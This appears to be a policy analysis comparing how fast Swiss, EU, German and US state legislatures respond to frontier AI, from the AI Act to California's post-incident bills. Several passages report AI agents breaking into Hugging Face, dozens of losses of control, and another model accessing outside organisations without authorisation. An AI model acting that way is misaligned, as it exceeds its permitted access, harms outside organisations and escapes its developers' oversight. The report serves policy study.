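The government has not published the draft, but its outline is fairly clear. General rules will cover only areas that touch fundamental rights, such as data protection, transparency and non-discrimination. Other legal changes will be sector-specific where possible. Burkhalter notes that the rules will apply mainly to public bodies. Industry dialogues, guidelines and voluntary commitments will supplement the law, and BAKOM has published a toolkit to help associations and companies write their own codes.

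This outline has no category for frontier models. BAKOM's overview expressly left aside security, infrastructure and education. The convention doesn't fill the gap, because it leaves out national security and lets each country choose how to deal with private companies. It does oblige countries to consider a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that they judge incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but a jump in capability alone doesn't trigger that clause.

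Swiss politicians have discussed the most capable models mainly as a foreign policy matter, because Geneva will host the next international AI summit in June 2027. Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat in the lower house, and 14 co-signatories filed a motion asking the government to use the summit to start work on a binding treaty on severe risks from highly capable AI. Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reported in November that the government partly shares the aim but rejected the motion. A month earlier, Schurter (2026) reported in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* that lower-house members from every parliamentary group wanted global AI risks at the centre of the summit.

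Ganghof's objection applies here, because the outcome alone does not show whether the procedure or the politicians' own wishes kept frontier models out of the plan. The theory predicts that having many people to satisfy shrinks what can pass, but the minister responsible, Albert Rösti, does not seem to want much more than the plan contains. He told reporters in July that international governance of AI is a good thing if it is "minimal", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026). A government with the same preferences but no cantons, consultation or referendum might have produced an equally narrow plan, only sooner.

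The procedure more clearly explains the timetable. If the consultation opens in April 2027 and the law moves at the pace of the second electronic identity law, a popular vote would follow in mid-2030. At the pace of the Data Protection Act, the new law would take effect at the end of 2033. By either date, the hacking ability that AISI measured in April 2026 will have been widely available for years, and the law would not address it anyway. The Federal Council could act faster only by using its emergency powers, which bypass the usual stages.

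Some cantons acted on AI before the federal government did. Zurich commissioned a study of the legal and ethical questions raised by AI in its administration, published in 2021. Since 2022 it has also run an "innovation sandbox" in which companies and public bodies try out AI projects with legal help from officials. In 2023 its government proposed that public bodies publish a register of the algorithmic decision systems they use that could affect fundamental rights. That same year, 94% of Geneva's voters approved a new constitutional right to digital integrity. These measures govern how a canton's own offices and residents deal with AI, and they are useful to a city that wants to know which software its welfare office relies on.

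### The AI Act and the arrival of ChatGPT

When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it sorted AI systems by what people use them for. It would ban a few uses, impose strict duties on "high-risk" ones such as hiring or credit scoring, and require transparency for some others. This approach does not easily fit a model that can write poems, screen job applicants or attack a network, depending on the request. The ministers' working groups had begun drafting clauses on general-purpose AI by late 2021, but these were still sketchy when OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

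| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT |
| 6 December 2022 | Ministers agree their position and leave the duties for general-purpose AI to a later Commission measure |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position, with duties for the models themselves |
| 9 December 2023 | Political agreement |
| 21 May 2024 | Ministers adopt the Act |
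| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans start to apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models start to apply |
| 2 August 2026 | AI Office can enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems apply, after a postponement |

Ministers and Parliament added the chapter on general-purpose models to the Commission's text, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from its research service. The chapter requires all providers to document their models. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. A model is automatically included in that group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can change this threshold without a new law.

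On the response-time test, noticing took almost no time, since millions of people were using ChatGPT within days. Deciding took almost 18 months, up to the ministers' final vote, and applying the rules took another 14 and a half. The rules therefore began to bind developers 32 months after ChatGPT's launch. The AI Office could not enforce them for a further year, until 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported. The period between the final vote and enforcement was longer than the time the EU had taken to decide.

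Even these figures make the procedure look somewhat faster than it is. ChatGPT appeared when an AI bill was already halfway through, so the negotiators could add a chapter to it. If a new capability arrives when no suitable bill is pending, the Commission has to prepare one first.

FCCR (2026), a regulation research centre at the Frankfurt School of Finance & Management, calls the Act's initial failure to foresee large language models a prime example of reactive rule-making that cannot keep pace. The criticism is fair about the 2021 text but weaker as an argument against the procedure, because hardly anybody in 2021 foresaw how quickly language models would spread, and the long negotiation gave the EU time to repair the omission. A faster legislature would have passed the 2021 version in 2022 and then needed a second law. The rules that later ran into trouble were the high-risk rules, which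 had been in the text from the beginning.

### Who enforces it, and what the German states objected to

The AI Office supervises only part of what the Act covers, while national authorities supervise most of the products and services in which people use AI, from medical devices to exam software. For example, the AI Office deals with the developer if a new model turns out to be able to break into networks, but a French authority deals with a school in Lyon that uses the same model to grade pupils unlawfully.

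This split keeps decisions about frontier AI largely in one place, which makes them quicker. The rest of the Act depends on 27 national governments. They had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, and fewer than half met the deadline in full. Germany was 361 days late. The Bundesnetzagentur (2026), the federal agency that also regulates telecoms and energy networks, announced on 29 July 2026 that it had taken up the role that day.

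Germany is a useful test of whether federalism caused the delay, because its 16 states, the Länder, have a say in national law through the Bundesrat, a chamber made up of their governments. (In Switzerland, *Bundesrat* is the German name of the Federal Council.) The cabinet approved the German bill on 11 February 2026. According to Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026), the Bundestag, the elected chamber, passed it on 11 June, and the Bundesrat consented on 10 July. The bill took 168 days from cabinet approval to entry into force. The other 193 days of delay passed before the Länder had a bill to vote on, partly because of a coalition collapse and an early election in the winter of 2024–25.

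The Länder did object, but they unexpectedly asked for the AI Act to be enforced mainly at federal or EU level, in a Bundesrat resolution of October 2025. In its reply, Bundesregierung (2026), the German government mostly declined. It preferred a hybrid in which existing authorities for machinery, medical devices, finance and media also supervise AI, so that companies keep the contacts they know. It argued that the constitution requires the Länder to supervise their own public bodies' use of AI.

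On 27 March 2026 the Bundesrat (2026) repeated its worries about the bill. It warned that up to 16 authorities might have to assess the same tax software separately, that specialists are scarce, and that different rulings could delay tools the police need. The bill put the Länder's one-off costs at €28,000, which the chamber considered unrealistic. The chamber asked for twelve months to set up the state authorities. It also asked that the Länder be allowed to hand supervision to the Bundesnetzagentur by treaty, which the bill did not allow. The law as passed does let the Länder delegate supervision to the agency. The Bundestag attached a resolution in favour of uniform supervision.

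On the same day, the Bundesrat also invoked subsidiarity against Brussels. Article 74(3) of the AI Act gives supervision of AI inside regulated products to the authority that already checks the product, a principle known as "one product, one authority". In its opinion on the EU's amending law, the Bundesrat (2026) called for the article's deletion, arguing that each member state should decide for itself how to organise this supervision. The state governments wanted to make it easier for Germany to centralise supervision under a single national authority, whereas subsidiarity is usually invoked in these debates to limit central authority.

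The complaint had little effect on the timetable. The Bundesrat issued it as an ordinary opinion, more than four months after the Commission's proposal, so it did not count towards the threshold that makes the Commission reconsider. The European Commission's reply, *Stellungnahme der Europäischen Kommission zu dem Beschluss des Bundesrates* (2026), is dated 17 June, the day after the Parliament voted on the law. In it, the Commission defends the rule as a way to avoid fragmented oversight and argues that it respects subsidiarity because the article already lets a state choose a different authority. Subsidiarity complaints of this sort barely delay EU legislation, but they also give regional governments very little power to stop or change it.

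### The Digital Omnibus: eight months, mostly to postpone

The amending law the Bundesrat was commenting on is the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Digital Policy Alert's timeline, the Commission announced it on 19 November 2025, and negotiators for Parliament and the ministers reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026. Parliament voted on 16 June and the ministers on 29 June, and the law took effect on 27 July. The process took 250 days, compared with 1,198 for the original Act.

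The EU used that speed mostly to delay its rules. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists later dates for the high-risk duties, lighter requirements for some companies and new prohibited practices, including "nudification" apps. Most high-risk systems now have until December 2027 instead of August 2026, and AI built into regulated products has until August 2028 instead of August 2027. The law also strengthened the centre by giving the AI Office a clearer supervisory role and wider enforcement powers, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The Commission had proposed that the Office supervise certain AI systems built on general-purpose models, as well as AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. Germany's federal government pushed for exceptions that would leave security agencies under national supervision,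 according to its second reply to the Länder (Bundesregierung, 2026).

A deadline explains much of the speed. Without the Omnibus, the high-risk duties would have started to apply on 2 August 2026, before the technical standards companies were meant to follow were ready. The Omnibus was finished six days before that date. Scharpf's trap depends on the old policy staying in place when governments do nothing, but here doing nothing would have brought in a new policy that most governments and companies thought unworkable. In Tsebelis's terms, the status quo was about to move away from what nearly everyone preferred, so the range of acceptable changes was large.

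The delay drew criticism from opposite sides. The Bundesrat's labour and social affairs committee argued in *Empfehlungen der Ausschüsse* (2026) that longer deadlines would leave potentially discriminatory systems in use without full regulation. The full chamber left that passage out and backed the link between deadlines and standards. Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and that Brussels has only given itself more time.

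The Omnibus shows that 27 governments and a parliament can agree on a change to AI law in about eight months. If the Commission had proposed a law on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and it had moved at the same pace, it would have entered into force on 13 December. That falls within the period, October 2026 to April 2027, in which Mythos-level hacking ability may become widely available. But eight months is better read as the lower end of how long the ordinary procedure takes. It doesn't include time for drafting, and the new law would still have to give companies time to comply. Imposing a duty on developers is also harder than postponing one, because companies with lawyers will oppose it from the start.

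### Whether slow consensus earns its time

Defenders of consensus say that it is worth the time because the resulting rules are more stable, people comply with them more readily, and the next government has less reason to repeal them. Arend Lijphart, who compared 36 democracies in *Patterns of Democracy*, argued that quick decisions are not necessarily wise ones and that policies with broad support are more likely to be carried out and to last.

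The AI Act's record on stability is mixed. The Commission proposed changing it less than sixteen months after it entered into force, before the high-risk duties had begun to apply. Such proposals were not unusual. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement published by the EU's diplomatic service, counts ten omnibus packages since February 2025, on subjects from farming to defence. An opponent of slow law-making could fairly question what three years of negotiation had achieved. However, the bans and the chapter on general-purpose models kept their dates. The EU wrote that chapter fastest, reaching a political agreement about a year after ChatGPT's release. One law is limited evidence, but nothing in it suggests that the provisions negotiated for longest were the most durable. The high-risk duties failed because they depended on standards that other bodies had to write, and more talks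 between ministers would not have solved that problem.

Governments were also slow to comply. Ministers from all 27 states had endorsed the Act, but most states missed the deadline for naming authorities. Agreement in Brussels seems to do little to help national ministries draft their own bills faster. The German case is more favourable, though on a smaller point. The Länder, which would have to run part of the system, spotted a practical problem, and the final law let them hand the task over. The Bundesrat's stage added only weeks.

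The strongest evidence for consensus is that it makes laws harder to reverse. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the largest models to report safety tests to the government, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. Nobody in Switzerland or the EU could have ended a law alone. The Omnibus needed majorities of states and of the Parliament, and it postponed duties but kept the framework.

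Switzerland's slowness also helped it once. If the Federal Council had copied the AI Act in February 2025, the Swiss Parliament might now be amending a bill to follow the EU's postponements. Waiting let the Swiss see the EU's mistakes first. This helps with rules on hiring software or welfare decisions, where harm builds up gradually, courts can correct some of it, and a clumsy rule can do damage of its own. It helps much less with a capability that becomes widely available six to twelve months after it first appears. Switzerland can learn from the EU's experience with high-risk systems and still have no one in 2027 or 2028 who is legally required to assess what the newest model can do to a Swiss hospital's network.

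## Many legislatures at once: the American states

In Switzerland and the EU, a rule takes effect only after enough governments, chambers or voters have agreed to one text. An American state can act alone. California does not need Nevada's consent to regulate a company in San Francisco, and if Texas rejects a rule, other states can still adopt it. The country therefore gets its first rule as soon as one legislature and one governor agree. Within each state, a bill still has to pass two chambers (one in Nebraska), and the governor can veto it. The fifty legislatures work in parallel, each on its own calendar.

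### When the legislatures meet

Only about ten of the fifty legislatures work more or less full time, including California's, New York's and Pennsylvania's. The others meet for a few weeks or months, usually from January, and their members go back to other jobs afterward. Utah's regular session lasts 45 days. New Hampshire pays each of its 400 representatives $100 a year. Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas hold a regular session only in odd-numbered years.

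AI capabilities can jump in any month. The table shows when five legislatures could next pass a law without a special session, starting from 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI told the public that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

| State | Regular session | Next ordinary chance after 21 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California | Most of the year; in 2026 until 31 August | August 2026, then January 2027 |
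| Illinois | January to the end of May, with a short veto session in autumn | Autumn 2026 |
| New York | January to early June | January 2027 |
| Texas | 140 days from January, odd years only | January 2027, then January 2029 |
| Florida | 60 days, in 2027 from March | March 2027 |

A Texas bill that fails by the end of May 2027 has to wait more than 19 months for the next regular session. If METR's latest doubling time held for that long, models' time horizons would grow about fortyfold.

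The states' fifty legislative calendars provide less year-round coverage than one might hope, because so many sessions fall between January and June. Dozens of legislatures are in session to respond to an AI capability that appears in February, but only a handful are in July.

Laws can also take months to come into force after they pass. An ordinary California statute takes effect on 1 January, at least 90 days after enactment, but a two-thirds vote in both chambers can bring it into force as soon as the governor signs. In Illinois, a bill passed after 31 May needs a three-fifths vote in both chambers to take effect before the following June.

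### Many AI laws, few about frontier models

State legislators were considering more than 1,500 AI bills by mid-June 2026, according to Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026), which also cites a Stanford University count of 150 AI-related bills that became law in 2025. Counts of the bills introduced in 2025 vary with the definition of an AI bill, but a common figure is somewhat above 1,100, so roughly one in eight passed.

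Most of these laws deal with particular uses of AI. The most active subject in 2026 was companion chatbots, which people use for conversation and emotional support. Tech Policy Press (2026) counted more than 100 bills on them and new laws in fourteen states. Republicans held the governorship and both chambers in eight of those states, and Democrats did in the other six. California's legislature passed AI bills that year covering employers, advertisers, healthcare providers and attorneys, among others (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). One of them, the "No Robo Bosses Act", would stop employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone.

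Only California, New York and Illinois have laws aimed at catastrophic risks from frontier models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Three laws in two years across fifty states is a rate of 3% per state per year. If every state had that chance independently of the others, at least one would pass such a law in 78% of years. The real odds depend on far fewer states, since all three laws come from large states that Democrats control.

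### What a governor can do between sessions

A governor can issue an executive order at any time to direct what state agencies study, what they buy and how fast they carry out existing laws. Outside a declared emergency, the order cannot create a new duty for a private company unless a statute already gives an agency the power to impose one.

The governor can also call legislators back for a special session, and in about a dozen states, including California and Texas, only the governor can. In California, a special session saves time because it is exempt from the rule that neither chamber may act on a bill until the 31st day after its introduction unless three-quarters of the members waive the wait. A law from a special session also takes effect on the 91st day after the session closes, rather than on the next 1 January.

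Attorneys general can investigate and sue under existing law all year, even when the legislature is not in session. In 43 states the voters elect them, so they do not need the governor's permission.

### From SB 1047 to three state laws

California's legislature passed its first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. The bill, written by state senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost above $100 million. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, hire outside auditors every year from 2026 and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

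OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill, while Anthropic wrote, after winning amendments, that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that a threshold based on size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), from the technology industry association CCIA, summarises his objection as being that the bill was too broad and not properly based on risk.

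Most of SB 1047's duties would have applied from January 2025 and would have been in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The bill's definition of a safety incident included a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested, and critical failures of technical controls, if the event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Lawyers could still have argued about whether the July break-in met that last condition, but the definition fit the break-in much better than the one California later adopted, under which state officials decided that OpenAI had nothing to report.

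After the veto, Newsom turned to a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. In their final report, published in June 2025, they recommended that companies disclose how they manage risk, that staff who raise concerns be legally protected, and that developers report incidents and let third parties test their claims. They also wrote that the evidence of weapons-related and loss-of-control risks had grown since their March draft. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie policy report with twelve co-authors, explains the reasoning behind this approach. A rule made too early may lock in ineffective requirements, while waiting leaves people exposed, so the state should first require companies to produce evidence that later rules can build on.

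State bills changed accordingly, moving away from liability and towards transparency (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, followed much of the experts' advice. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it has been in force since 1 January 2026. Like the vetoed bill, it has a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, although Newsom had objected to thresholds based on size.

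New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. That version, too, barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only on 19 December, on terms that changed the text. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, found that the changes brought it closer to the Californian law. They removed the ban on release and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. This was the second time a governor had kept a legislature's ban on dangerous releases from taking effect.

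Illinois came third. Its legislature sent SB 315 to Governor JB Pritzker on 26 June 2026, according to DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The bill requires an independent auditor to review whether a developer follows its own safety policies (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI endorsed it after opposing earlier bills of this type, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) by Engine, a group that lobbies for startups. OpenAI believes similar laws in several big states can add up to a national standard, a pattern it likened to federalism in reverse.

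| | Covers | Main duties | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Safety protocol, shutdown ability, yearly audits, no release at unreasonable risk | Never; vetoed |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; several duties only with revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new model, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | 1 January 2026 |
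| RAISE Act (New York, 2025, amended 2026) | Nearly the same as SB 53 | Like SB 53, with faster incident reports and a state oversight office | January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | Nearly the same as SB 53 | Like SB 53, with independent audits | Audits from 2028 |

The three laws share their scope and definitions, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center argues that they therefore form one coherent regime, surprisingly close to the EU's AI Act. They do resemble the Act on reporting and documentation. But the state laws largely let the developer decide how much risk is acceptable and then hold it to that decision, so a company with a weak framework can comply fully.

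California has also not always moved as fast as its reputation suggests. SB 53 took effect 37 months after ChatGPT's launch, five months later than the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. California could enforce its law sooner, however. Its attorney general could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from the first day, seven months before the AI Office could enforce the EU duties. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, most of its duties would have applied 25 months after ChatGPT's launch.

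### California after the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July 2026 came 41 days before California's legislative session ended, and legislators were on summer recess for the first part of that time. On 10 August, Cal OES told legislators that the break-in had not met the reporting threshold. They did not change the definition in the remaining three weeks, though in principle they could have, because a chamber can replace the text of a pending bill and vote on it once the new version has been public for 72 hours.

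The two AI oversight bills that Newsom signed in the second week of September had been before the legislature since early 2025. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. As with the AI Act after ChatGPT, the measures that could pass soon after the event were those already under way.

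| Date (2026) | Days since disclosure | Step | Effect on frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–13 September | About 50 | Newsom signs SB 813 and AB 1405 | Rules for verifiers and auditors |
| 18 September | 59 | Executive order | None directly; instructs state agencies |
| 23 September | 64 | Newsom names four expert advisers | None |
| 30 September | 71 | Attorney general serves a subpoena | OpenAI must answer |
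| 16 November | 118 | Attorney general sues OpenAI | None unless a court grants an order |
| 18 November | 120 | State publishes its recommendations | None |
| 7 December | 139 | Legislators introduce new bills | None |

The September order told agencies to carry out the two new laws faster. It also asked for recommendations on independent evaluators inside AI companies, an emergency shutoff for frontier models and a wider definition of reportable incidents (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight*, 2026). The order did not itself require a shutoff (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026). The legislature had passed a shutoff requirement two years before, in a bill that Newsom vetoed (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026).

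The advisers included Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who studies how law can govern AI, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026). They had less than eight weeks. The agencies' 85-page report was due on 16 November and appeared two days later. In Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state proposed to set baseline safety standards itself instead of leaving them to the companies, and to gain powers to order a shutdown and to cap the use of AI to build its own successors. The agencies wrote, "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately," as quoted in *Newsom* by AI Special Session, a campaign for immediate action.

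### The lawsuit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta, who did not need to wait for the report, announced an investigation in September and sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. In the Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state argues that the break-in was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards from models while it experiments with them, and ran models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how strictly it controlled the tests. The company had publicly disclosed 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it admitted to investigators, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

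The complaint's caption cites the state's ban on unfair business practices and its public nuisance law, which dates from 1872 and covers harm to rights that a whole community shares. It does not cite SB 53. A prosecutor can use general laws like these soon after an incident because they do not depend on anyone having foreseen the technology. But the state has to persuade a judge that testing a model badly is an unfair practice or a nuisance, and it is far from certain to succeed.

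Money is unlikely to be the main threat. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000. Courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of customers misled, which could make the total vastly larger. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged conduct.

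A court order could matter more, since it might require OpenAI to change how it tests models, but it would bind only OpenAI. OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri objected that the suit appears to single out one company over a problem every major laboratory has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That objection may not help OpenAI much in court, but it fairly describes the limits of a lawsuit. An Anthropic model had also gained unauthorised access to outside organisations, and a judgment against OpenAI would place no duty on Anthropic.

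### The December bills

Members of California's new legislature introduced AI bills on 7 December, the day they were sworn in. One of them, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, would amend SB 53. Her office acknowledges in *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) that it is unclear whether any of the past year's incidents met the reporting threshold. The bill would expand the definition of a reportable incident to cover the summer's losses of control, cut the reporting deadline to 24 hours and put state-assigned evaluators inside the largest developers.

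State senator Josh Becker's SB 27 would go further by limiting how much computing power companies may devote to AI that improves itself, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reported that the package also includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

AB 1 has strong backing. The speaker of the Assembly is a co-author, and Bonta is formally sponsoring both AB 1 and SB 27. In *RTFB*, a close reading of the two bills, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) supports both and expects AB 1 to pass in similar form. He foresees serious objections to SB 27's central provisions, and cites an OpenAI employee who likes parts of the bill but worries about caps on a fraction of computing power. Mowshowitz writes that a year earlier he would not have endorsed such a bill, for fear that the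 state would apply it badly or too aggressively. He changed his mind because he thinks self-improving AI could be less than a year away.

For now these are proposals. SB 53, which predates the break-in, still sets the frontier-safety duties for developers in California. New York's duties, also written before the break-in, take effect in January 2027.

### Was California quick?

The case for California rests largely on the contrast with Washington. Within two months of the disclosure the governor had issued an order, within four months the attorney general had sued, and within five months legislators had published detailed bills. Newsom's office said in September that no federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents, and Congress had still not passed one in December. For comparison, a single consultation in Switzerland takes about 139 days.

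Part of that contrast is unfair, because it compares state orders and bills with federal statutes. Newsom's order came eight and a half weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. The White House had issued its June order eight to twelve weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Both executives moved at about the same speed, and both acted by instructing public agencies.

A sceptic can point out that on day 139 no frontier developer had any new safety duty because of the incident. By the response-time test, California had not yet completed its response. By then OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra, which is far better at hacking than July's GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the danger in July came from models being tested inside a company, it can recur with every new research model, long before anything goes on sale.

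The sceptic's measurement is right, but it does not show that Californians were slow to agree. After the session closed, the state finished only work that the governor or the attorney general could do without legislators, such as signing an order, serving a subpoena or filing a suit. The legislature was out of session for 98 of the 139 days, from 31 August to 7 December. Newsom publicly raised the idea of a special session in mid-September but did not call one.

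The two months of study shaped the December bills, which take up the report's recommendations and in places go further. Legislators probably needed that time to work out the provisions on embedded evaluators and shutdown orders, but they could probably have widened the definition of a reportable incident without it, plausibly as early as August, when they had already learned of the gap at the Cal OES hearing.

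The remaining delay depends heavily on procedure. The session starts in earnest on 4 January 2027, the day Newsom hands over to Governor-elect Xavier Becerra. Newsom would have preferred to pass the bills in a special session, but Becerra will probably decide whether to call one, according to Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*. In the meantime, Newsom planned a further order so that agencies could prepare for laws that had not yet passed. The table shows when AB 1 would take effect by three routes, using assumed dates for the votes.

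| Route | In force | Days since disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Regular session, two-thirds majority, governor signs on 31 March 2027 | 31 March 2027 | 253 |
| Special session that closes on 31 January 2027, simple majority | 2 May 2027 | 285 |
| Regular session, simple majority, governor signs in September 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 529 |

Democrats held more than two-thirds of the seats in both chambers of the last legislature, so the first route is plausible. Becerra said in November that he intends "to move quickly" on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority. If he and the legislature use the ordinary procedure, the same text will take effect nine months later.

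## Acting without a new law: emergency powers and existing regulators

Governor Newsom could sign an order and Attorney General Bonta could sue while California's legislature was away because both were using powers they already had. Other governments can also act this way. An executive can declare an emergency and make temporary rules itself, or a regulator can apply an existing law to a new product. Either can happen within days, but emergency rules require an event that counts as an emergency, and enforcement requires a company that has broken a rule.

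### What the emergency clauses allow

| Power | Who uses it | What it allows | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss constitution, Article 185 | The Federal Council alone | Ordinances and orders against existing or imminent threats of serious disruption to public order or security | After six months, unless the government has sent parliament a bill |
| Swiss constitution, Article 165 | A majority of all members in each chamber of parliament | A federal law that takes effect at once, before any referendum | On a date in the law, or after a year if opponents force a referendum and voters have not approved it |
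| EU treaty, Article 122 | The Commission proposes and the ministers decide by qualified majority | Measures suited to "the economic situation", or financial aid to a member state | The treaty sets no date, but the ministers' lawyers hold that measures must be temporary |
| State of emergency in California | The governor | Orders with the force of law, and suspension of some statutes | When the governor or the two chambers end it |

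The Federal Council can act under Article 185 of the Swiss constitution (1999) without a vote in parliament. The six-month limit comes from the *Government and Administration Organisation Act* (1997). Under the same Act, if the Council issues an order to a particular company or person instead of making general rules, it must inform the responsible body in parliament within 24 hours.

Under Article 165 of the Swiss constitution, a referendum on an urgent law is held after the law has taken effect. This saves the 100-day wait for signatures, but parliament still has to meet and agree. In 2022 the Swiss government, the Federal Council, wanted a rescue scheme for large electricity companies. The urgent law took four and a half months from bill to final vote, but the energy company Axpo needed credit sooner. The Federal Council therefore started the scheme by emergency ordinance more than three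 weeks before the vote.

The EU's clause is faster than its ordinary procedure because it leaves out the European Parliament. On 20 July 2022 the Commission proposed that member states cut their gas use after Russia reduced supplies, and the ministers adopted the regulation 16 days later, with Hungary and Poland voting against. Mańko (2025), in *Legal bases in Article 122 TFEU*, describes a long dispute about what else the clause covers. The ministers' own lawyers have said that measures must be economic in nature. The head of the Commission's legal service, writing privately, would include non-economic measures with significant economic consequences. A study for the Parliament pointed out that the first paragraph does not mention an emergency, and that the ministers have used it to set up permanent frameworks that they activate in a crisis.

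The Parliament is trying to narrow this power. On 20 August 2025 it asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul SAFE, a €150 billion programme of defence loans that the ministers had adopted under Article 122, according to Finabel (2026), a European organisation for cooperation between armies. A contributor to the Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, objects that the Commission keeps using a power meant as an exception. Article 122 also doesn't guarantee speed, since SAFE took 69 days from proposal to adoption.

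Each American state has its own emergency statute. California's lists the conditions that can justify a proclamation, including fire, epidemic and "cyberterrorism", and requires that they be too large for a single city or county to handle. In 2021 Pennsylvania's voters limited a governor's declaration to 21 days unless the legislature extends it. Governors have already used these powers to respond to computer attacks. Louisiana's governor declared an emergency in July 2019 after ransomware hit several school districts. The declaration let the state send National Guard and police specialists to help, but it imposed nothing on whoever had written the software.

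### The rescue of Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse, then Switzerland's second-largest bank, had been losing deposits since October 2022. On Wednesday 15 March 2023 the chairman of its largest shareholder ruled out investing more, and that night Credit Suisse asked the Swiss National Bank (SNB) for emergency loans. The Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) later reconstructed the following days in its *Teilentscheid vom 1. Oktober 2025* (2025).

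| March 2023 | Step |
|---|---|
| Thursday 16 | SNB grants credit of about CHF 48 billion under its ordinary rules |
| Thursday 16 | Federal Council issues an emergency ordinance allowing further loans, some with a federal guarantee |
| Friday 17 | SNB grants another CHF 20 billion |
| Sunday 19, 16:24 | Credit Suisse urges FINMA, the financial regulator, not to write off a class of its bonds |
| Sunday 19, 20:00 | Federal Council amends the ordinance to let FINMA order such a write-off |
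| Sunday 19, 22:01 | FINMA delivers the order |

That evening the finance minister also announced that UBS, the country's largest bank, would take over Credit Suisse. This was four days after the crisis became acute, and the regulator had used a new legal power within about two hours of its creation. The public knew only part of this as it happened. The SNB had announced on Wednesday that it would lend to the bank if needed, but the government did not publish Thursday's ordinance until Sunday, according to a summary of the Federal Supreme Court's May 2025 judgment (Bundesgericht, 2025).

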